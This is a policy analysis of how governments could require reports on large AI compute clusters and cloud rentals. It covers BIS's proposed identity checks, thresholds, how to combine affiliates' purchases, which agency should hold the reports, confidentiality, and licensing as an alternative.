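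The proposed identity checks would have applied to any American company that rented out or resold processing, storage or networking on which customers could run their own software, even as a free trial. Each company would have collected names, postal addresses, payment details, email and IP addresses and telephone numbers from everyone who applied for an account. It would then have verified the identities of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. It would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

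BIS had no direct authority over foreign resellers, so the proposal covered them through their American suppliers. A US provider would have been allowed to do business only with foreign resellers that ran similar identity checks, and would have had to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that a reseller was failing to do so.

The narrower AI duty would have required a provider to report when it knew, or thought it highly probable, that a deal with a foreign customer could let that customer train a large model capable of helping with cyber attacks. BIS would have published the technical definition of such a model separately and updated it as the technology changed. If the customer bought through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have reported to the American provider, which would have passed the report to the government.

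Each report to the office would have included the customer's identity and contact details, the estimated number of operations in the training run, and the run's expected start and completion dates.

If country C in the example were the United States, the American provider would have had to report the developer in A, even though the chips were in B. But the deal could easily have fallen outside the rule. BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and cloud companies commonly sign contracts with foreign customers through them. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, serves most European customers through a company in Luxembourg. The AI duty also did not apply to American customers, so if A were the United States, the provider would have reported nothing.

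BIS received 21 comments on an earlier outline of the identity checks in 2021. Some commenters said skilled hackers would evade the checks. Most expected substantial costs, and some warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would send customers to foreign competitors. Several argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the president's order, and BIS agreed. According to Heim and colleagues, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications later criticised the checks as ineffective, intrusive and bad for American competitiveness.

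These objections are strongest against making every small web host check every foreign customer. BIS could only estimate that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably rented out no computing. The AI reports would have concerned very few customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars or more, and a provider can afford to check who they are. Combining the two duties in one rule made the AI reports, which were the useful part, look as burdensome as the customer checks.

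BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024, and there is no sign that it ever issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as a proposal, but the summary is based on a copy of the document from March 2025. BIS could still finish the identity checks, because a presidential notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency behind the 2021 order for another year from April 2026. The same notice records that the 2023 order, which had called for the AI reports, was revoked.

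### Three countries and three reporting offices

Countries may not all have the same law, and each of the three governments in the example has a different reason to want a report. Country A's government wants to know what its developer is building. The building is in Country B, whose government can send inspectors. Country C's government has authority over the provider, which holds the billing records.

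A reporting law based on a company's nationality and one based on the chips' location can both fail to cover the same chips. For example, if an American company's Singaporean subsidiary had 60,000 chips in Brazil, apparently neither BIS's 2024 proposal for quarterly notices nor the EU's data-centre database would have covered them.

Suppose a developer in country A rents 60,000 chips in country B from a provider based in country C. If all three countries require notices, each will record the same 60,000 chips, and anyone adding up the national figures would get 180,000, three times the real number. The reporting offices could avoid this by giving each cluster one reference number and recording whether the company filing owns, operates or rents it. They could then add up chips by location to get a country's total, and by who controls them to get the total compute available to a developer.

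**Gaps between thresholds.** Suppose A requires a report at 50,000 chips, B at 100 megawatts and C at 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. The servers for 60,000 H100s draw about 77 megawatts and perform about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ of those operations per second. The deal exceeds only A's threshold, so only the developer files, and A has no second record to check the developer's notice against. This can happen even when each threshold looks reasonable by itself and nobody breaks up the deal to avoid reporting.

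Heim and colleagues note that EU data-protection law mainly protects individuals and places fewer limits on information about companies. A notice that a named company rented 60,000 chips should therefore raise few data-protection problems. The identity checks are more sensitive because Egan and Heim's list includes the owners' dates of birth, home addresses and identification numbers. The offices could routinely exchange the company's name and the chip details, and release information about individuals only on request.

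Commercial secrecy may be harder to deal with. A provider's contract may let it disclose what the law requires, but this exception may not cover foreign law. Some governments also restrict disclosure directly. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official permission. A foreign reporting office may not count as either, but a Chinese provider would take a risk by assuming so.

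A country can fine its own developers, but it may have no power over a provider that has no staff or property there. If the country has no reporting law, or the developer ignores it, the government learns nothing. The provider's home country can still require the provider to report, which is a good reason to start with the countries where the largest providers are based. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, and that US technology companies owned most of them. A US reporting duty on providers could therefore cover much of the world's rented compute, but only if it included their foreign subsidiaries. Over time, customers who disliked the duty could move to providers elsewhere.

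### Three ways to close the gaps

Country B could require the foreign provider to appoint a local representative to file its reports, answer questions and accept legal papers. The EU's AI Act already requires most foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to appoint one. B has leverage to insist on this because the data centre needs permits and electricity there. A has less leverage, since it may only be able to stop the developer from using the provider.

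A representative gives officials someone to contact but does not give them the provider's records. If head office in C withholds the developer's name, the representative cannot report it. The arrangement also becomes expensive for a provider with sites in 20 countries, which would need a representative in each one, all filing separate forms and possibly using different definitions of a cluster.

**Reports from both ends.** The developer could report the rental to A while the provider reports it to C, and the two offices could compare the notices, much as nuclear authorities compare reports from the sender and receiver of a shipment. Suppose the developer reports renting 60,000 chips for 90 days, but the provider reports 150 days. If the chips run at 34 per cent of peak performance, the extra 60 days allow about 10²⁶ more operations, which could mean that a second reportable model was trained.

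Requiring both the developer and its foreign compute provider to report is the most effective way to expose a false report. It works only if both countries impose the duty, use the same reference number and routinely exchange notices. It helps less when the developer and provider belong to the same group, because one head office can make sure the two notices agree.

**Recognition of another country's filing.** The provider could file once in C, and A and B could accept a copy instead of requiring their own forms. Tax authorities have done something similar since 2016. A multinational group with revenue of at least €750 million generally files one report, which breaks down its profits and taxes by country, with the tax authority in its parent company's country. That authority sends copies to the other countries where the group operates. If it doesn't collect or share the report, those countries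 can require the local subsidiary to file it.

In the example, the provider would send C a notice naming the developer in A and the site in B, and C would forward it to both. A and B could accept the notice only if C's threshold were at least as low as theirs and its form covered everything they needed. They would also have to trust C to forward notices promptly, even when its government wanted to protect the provider. If it didn't, B could demand a report from the data centre's operator, and A could bar its developers from renting from providers in C. This would give providers a reason to press their own government to take part, since they would otherwise have to report separately in every country where they did business.

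## How the designs compare

Countries can accept one another's notices only if their rules are similar, and so far the rules differ on almost every point. This table shows who reports and when under the systems in force and the main proposals.

| System | Who reports | What triggers the report | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS cluster proposal (2024) | companies with large clusters or training runs | acquiring, training, or planning either within six months | over 10²⁰ operations per second; over 10²⁶ operations in training | quarterly |
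| S. 5616 (2024) | data-centre owners | owning a large site | 10²⁰ operations per second | left to regulation |
| EU AI Act | model providers | meeting the threshold, or knowing they will | 10²⁵ operations in training | two weeks |
| EU data-centre report | site operators | a calendar year of operation | 500 kilowatts | 15 May |
| BIS export report (2026) | exporters | shipping AI chips to US-owned recipients in five countries | any controlled AI chip | first business day of the next month |
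| Malaysian plan | data-centre operators | importing US-controlled chips | not set | not set |
| US cash reports | banks and others | a cash transaction | over $10,000 in a day | 15 days |
| US merger notices | buyer and target | a planned acquisition | a holding over $133.9 million | 30 days before completion |
| CIRCIA (cyber incidents) | companies in 16 sectors | a serious incident or ransom payment | set by the final rule | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom |
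| Euratom supply contracts | both parties | signing a contract | small quantities exempt | 10 working days |
| IAEA accounts | governments | nuclear material moving | grams, for plutonium | 30 days after the month ends |
| MIRI draft treaty | governments | holding a chip cluster | over 16 H100-equivalents | 120 days, then every 90 |

The next table shows where each report goes and what can happen if nobody files it, as of early December 2026.

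| System | Recipient | Who else sees it | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS cluster proposal | BIS | not public | possible prosecution | never finalised |
| S. 5616 | new Commerce office | staff on loan from eight agencies | up to $1 million a day | lapsed |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | the public sees a list of models | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | in force |
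| EU data-centre report | national scheme or EU database | Commission and member state; the public sees totals | set by each member state | in force |
| BIS export report | BIS | not public | about $370,000 or twice the transaction's value | in force |
| Malaysian plan | ministry not yet chosen | US government, on request | not set | bill expected in 2027 |
| US cash reports | FinCEN | 464 agencies | fines; prison for structuring | in force |
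| US merger notices | FTC and Justice Department | some states get their own copy | up to $53,088 a day (2025) | in force |
| CIRCIA | CISA | other federal agencies | subpoena, then court action | final rule under review |
| Euratom supply contracts | Euratom Supply Agency | nobody, without the parties' consent | the contract is void | in force |
| IAEA accounts | IAEA | not public | referral to the UN Security Council | in force |
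| MIRI draft treaty | international technical body | the US and China | loss of chip supply; force as a last resort | proposal |

Three of the AI duties are in force: the EU's two and the BIS export report. None of them requires anyone to report that a developer has rented a large amount of compute.

### Where to send the reports

The body that receives the reports needs the legal power to demand them, staff who understand them, secure systems, and enough independence to keep working when the government changes. No candidate body in the United States is strong on all four.

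An export-control agency has the best legal starting point. BIS can already compel answers through industrial surveys and inspect exporters' records. Its staff know the chips, and the law already requires it to keep licence applications confidential. Its weakness is a lack of independence. The 2023 cluster duty did not survive a change of president, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November 2026 export rule. Developers might also be less frank with an agency that spends much of its time investigating exporters.

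A technical institute would make better use of the notices. Staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models, could estimate what a developer might train on 60,000 chips and ask sensible questions about its plans. But CAISI works with developers by agreement and cannot compel them to answer. Policing their filings could make them less willing to cooperate.

The Energy Department's main advantage is security, because it has guarded nuclear-weapons secrets for decades. It also runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its statistical arm already conducts compulsory surveys of energy companies, but Congress would have to extend that survey power to chips and cloud contracts. The department buys large AI systems for its own laboratories, so it would collect confidential reports about its own suppliers.

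With an interagency committee, trade, energy and security officials would all read the same notice, and no single department could easily ignore it. But someone would still have to run the database and chase late filers, as the Treasury does for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments. Even the two agencies that review mergers sometimes spend part of their 30-day review period arguing over which of them will investigate. A committee is a good way to share reports, but Congress would still have to choose a department to host it.

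ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. The agency would have a panel of commissioners with staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. This is the most independent of the designs, but a similar structure at the FTC did not prevent President Trump from dismissing its two Democratic members in 2025. ControlAI suggests funding the agency through fees, which would make it less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies it regulates. A new agency would also start without records, secure systems or staff with security clearances.

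ControlAI accepts that moving the work out of Commerce has many advantages and disadvantages. It would also consider Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a committee like CFIUS. It recommends against giving the work to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies.

A self-regulatory body could hire engineers more easily than an agency could, but it would have power only over its members. It is also the weakest choice for holding confidential purchase records, because competitors of the companies filing them would help govern it.

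If the office only records hardware, legal power is the hardest of the four to supply from outside, because the office can borrow engineers from CAISI and the Energy Department, as S. 5616 planned, but not the right to demand answers. That favours BIS, or a separate office beside it in Commerce, with a duty written into statute. If the office also had to judge training plans, it would need CAISI's expertise every day, and the case for BIS would be weaker.

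### The event that triggers a report

Requiring companies to report when they order or reserve chips gives the earliest warning, sometimes by years, but their plans can change afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements, notes in its *Methodology* that construction on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. A law that requires a report when chips are ordered therefore also needs to require a second notice if the company changes or cancels the order.

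Delivery is the easiest event to prove, because the seller, the shipper and the buyer all have paperwork. The BIS export reports and the IAEA's accounts both depend on such movements. But delivered chips can sit in boxes for months, and a developer that rents its compute never takes delivery of the chips it uses.

If the trigger is switching the machines on, the office learns how much compute is ready to use. But large sites open in stages, so the law has to specify how much growth requires a new notice. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 764,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power) in late October and 1,019,000 on 1 November.

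Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes a rule from an older dataset, under which a cluster got a new entry if its performance rose by more than 20 per cent or most of its chips changed. This rule works for small clusters but is too loose for the largest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site grew by 19 per cent in October 2026, from 686,000 to 818,000 H100-equivalents, so the rule would not require a notice. Yet the new machines could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, more than twice the 2023 order's threshold for an entire cluster. A law could avoid this by requiring a notice for any addition above a fixed size.

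A change of control or use can make an accurate record misleading, so some designs require a new report when either changes. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. A report from 2024, when the site opened, would not have named Anthropic. However, nothing physical happens when control changes, so officials have to rely on contracts. Cloud customers also change constantly, so the law would need to exempt very short rentals to keep the number of notices manageable.

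Two notices would cover most of these cases, one when a company commits to the compute and another when it gains control of working machines or passes them to someone else.

### One purchase, six affiliates

Suppose a group buys 60,000 H100s through six affiliates, 10,000 each. The parent company wholly owns four of them. It owns 40 per cent of each of the other two and has no right to appoint most of their directors. The reporting threshold is 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity. Whether anyone has to report depends on how the law combines the affiliates' purchases.

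| What the law counts | H100s counted | Operations per second | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| each company separately | 10,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | no |
| each cluster, with the chips at two unconnected sites | 30,000 | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | no |
| the parent and the companies it controls, as in US merger law | 40,000 | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | no |
| the parent and companies in which it owns at least 25 per cent | 60,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | yes |
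| all companies using the chips for a joint project | 60,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | yes |

The merger test misses the purchase because two of the affiliates are only partly owned. AI companies often use joint ventures and financing vehicles, so this is a realistic gap. A 25 per cent test, like the one BIS proposed for identifying the owners of foreign cloud customers, closes this gap. But the other owners of those two affiliates would also have to count the same chips, and the office would have to remove the duplicates. The joint-project test comes closest to what a government wants to know, but officials would have to prove that the companies shared a plan.

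Timing can also determine whether the group has to report. If the affiliates buy one after another, the first five purchases total 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just under the threshold, and the sixth triggers the report. But if the law counts only purchases in the past 180 days, as merger rules do for assets bought from one seller, a group that makes one purchase every two months would never have to report, because no 180-day period would include more than four purchases. A test based on everything the group holds avoids this problem.

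All of these results assume 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the full 60,000 chips perform only 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so nobody reports under any of the five rules. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, which is a good reason to name that format in the law.

### Fixed or adjustable thresholds

In 2024 BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. A site-by-site table from Epoch AI suggests that by 11 June 2026, 34 AI data centres had at least 50,500 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. About 25 would have passed it in 16-bit arithmetic, assuming their chips run at half the speed. The totals are now roughly 45 in 8-bit and 35 in 16-bit, counting four more large sites in the autumn updates, if the openings that the table predicted for later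 in the year happened on time.

These cluster counts are rough estimates. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent, so some large sites are probably missing. However, Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre even if no network connects them, and some of those sites would not be a single cluster under the 2023 order.

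The number of companies has grown much less than the number of sites. The 34 sites in June had only nine named owners, and Google owned 12 of the sites. The table named no owner for two others. A fixed threshold would therefore not yet cover many ordinary businesses, though it would produce more notices from the same few companies.

The 2023 threshold distinguishes less and less between large computing sites as they grow. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which is 29 times the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine in 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 200 times the threshold. The threshold for models has the same problem, because more models are expected to exceed it. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations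 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and projected that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027.

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that companies can check it for themselves and officials cannot quietly raise it until nobody has to report. An adjustable threshold can follow the technology, but the direction it should move depends on the government's aim. A government that wants to watch only the leading developers should raise it as the largest clusters grow. One that worries about a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, should lower it, because better algorithms let a smaller cluster train a model with that capability each year.

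A formula could adjust the threshold as hardware grows. To qualify for Epoch AI's older dataset, a cluster generally needed, when it opened, at least 1 per cent of the performance of the largest known cluster. With Colossus 2 as the largest, the same rule would set the threshold at about 14,750 H100-equivalents. A formula for algorithmic progress would be less simple, because people disagree about how to measure it. Heim and colleagues recommend regular reviews. Congress could let the office make limited changes to the threshold after each review and require new legislation for larger ones.

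The choice between chips and electrical power is easier. Power is simpler to check from outside, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. But compute per megawatt varies far more than this margin of error. By Epoch's estimates, Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, has about 270. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision would take about 43 megawatts with Colossus 2's mix of chips and 188 with the Wuhu site's.

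A threshold of 100 megawatts would cover a site like Wuhu, with about half the compute of the 2023 threshold, but miss a 90-megawatt site like Colossus 2 with about twice the compute. Outside estimates of a site's chips can also be unreliable. In early November, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the Wuhu site's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate barely changed. The legal threshold should be set in chips, weighted by speed, with electricity records as a check.

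### Whether a large cluster still points to a dangerous model

Recent research has weakened the link between large training runs and dangerous models, and better algorithms are the best-known reason. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, to get similar capabilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original run's compute. The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

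A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute at inference, either letting it reason for longer or having it produce many answers and choosing the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) finds that any extra training this requires can be very small compared with the improvement. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold laws and finds that all of them count the operations used in training and none attaches a duty to inference.

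A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that developers could also spread large training runs over many small sites, at a higher cost.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these findings, so they make more modest claims for thresholds. *Beyond Training* still describes them as "a useful pre-screen" for models that might be highly capable, with other rules applying once a model is in use. Sastry and colleagues expect that training across many sites would still take enormous resources. They think the most capable models will still need the most compute unless additional compute stops improving models or training across many sites becomes practical.

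These criticisms apply less strongly to a duty to report hardware than to a threshold for training runs. A notice that a company controls 60,000 chips is accurate whether the chips train a model or run one, so it covers inference without a special rule. A company can avoid a threshold for each cluster by splitting a run among six sites, but this doesn't avoid a threshold for its group's total holdings. Distillation and better algorithms are a harder problem because they let a small team do without a large cluster.

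### Protecting the database

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts confidential commercial information, but the agency may have to defend each document's exemption in court. Congress can avoid these disputes by exempting a whole class of filings, as it has for bank reports, merger notices and cyber-incident reports. A compute-reporting law would need the same exemption. If states also received copies, their public-records laws could apply, so the exemption would have to cover those copies too.

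An exemption does not prevent theft. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished financial results, which traders used to make at least $4.1 million, according to the commission. In January 2024 an intruder got into a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) system that held security reports from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the files, but it had to warn the companies that someone might have seen them.

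The damage from a stolen compute file would depend on its contents. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the compute at many of the largest sites, often with the owner and likely user, so a thief would gain little from that information. Future orders and each customer's share of a site would be worth much more to a rival.

With this public tracking, a government may not need reports to get a rough picture of the largest sites. But Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes cannot show who uses it or how much of it they use, because those deals are often secret. A reporting duty would be worth having mainly to collect that information, which also needs the most protection.

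The office could reduce the risk by storing customers' names separately from site details, deleting planned orders once better records replace them, and logging every search. It could also answer other agencies' questions one at a time, whereas FinCEN gives hundreds of agencies direct access to its records.

Publishing too much can also make owners less open. Epoch AI hid the names of Chinese systems in its older dataset, partly because attention from American think tanks had reportedly made Chinese sources less forthcoming. Publishing regular national totals after a delay would be safer than publishing a list of sites.

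The law also has to limit how officials use the notices. Tax officials could use them to check companies' claims about their equipment, competition officials to study the cloud market, and the military to find chips to requisition. Each use might be defensible, but each gives companies another reason to interpret the reporting requirements as narrowly as they can. The law could allow officials to use the notices to pursue false filings and export offences, and require a court order for any other use.

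### Civil liberties and competition

Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring computation could expose information that individuals have a legitimate interest in keeping private, because people now do much of their work, reading and private communication on computers. Reports of very large acquisitions pose much less of this risk. A site like Colossus 2, but only large enough to reach 10²⁰ operations per second, would cost about $1.6 billion, based on Epoch's estimate of $38 billion in capital cost per gigawatt. Heim and colleagues argue that customer checks on direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute would have almost no effect on consumers' privacy.

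The more serious worry is that the reporting duty will spread to more of the industry. Sastry and colleagues describe a sceptic's fear that customer checks with a high threshold today will eventually cover a sizeable part of the AI industry. This might happen much sooner if an official could lower the threshold at will. Limits in the statute would help, as would the internal inspectors, whistleblower protections and public reports that Heim and colleagues recommend.

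Critics also fear that regulation will favour established companies. The cost of filing is a weak reason for this fear, since the paperwork would be light and few start-ups would have to file. Confidentiality matters more, because a leak would probably hurt a young developer more than an established one. The young developer's first large order would reveal its strategy, while another order from Google would reveal very little.

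Sastry and colleagues also note that digital industries have grown partly because most computing requires no permission. Unlike a licensing requirement, a reporting duty lets buyers acquire compute without first getting approval.

### Licensing compute instead

ControlAI proposes three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and another to build an application on a licensed model. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence to operate above 10¹⁷ operations per second. To keep it, they would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities.

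The case for licensing is that a licensing agency can refuse or impose conditions, while a reporting office cannot stop anything. Licensing would also produce better records, because a provider that failed to track its hardware could lose the right to operate. Routine approvals can be quick, as at Euratom's agency, which has only 10 working days to sign or refuse a fuel contract.

ControlAI's compute threshold is a thousandth of the one in the 2023 order. About 51 H100s reach it in 8-bit arithmetic, and they would have cost around $1.6 million in 2025. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would need nearly eight years to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which a developer needs a training licence. A low threshold makes it harder to spread a training run among many small providers, but it would put university laboratories and small cloud companies through an approval process because of what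 someone might do with many such sites combined.

A licensing agency could also misuse its power, for example by delaying a favoured company's rival or attaching conditions unrelated to safety. If run badly, it could stop useful work, whereas a badly run reporting office would leave the government uninformed.

A reporting office and a licensing office would need the same customer names, chip counts and rules for combining affiliates' totals. A government could therefore begin with reports and consider licences later, once it knew how many companies licensing would affect. Opponents of licensing can reasonably see that as a reason to resist the reports.
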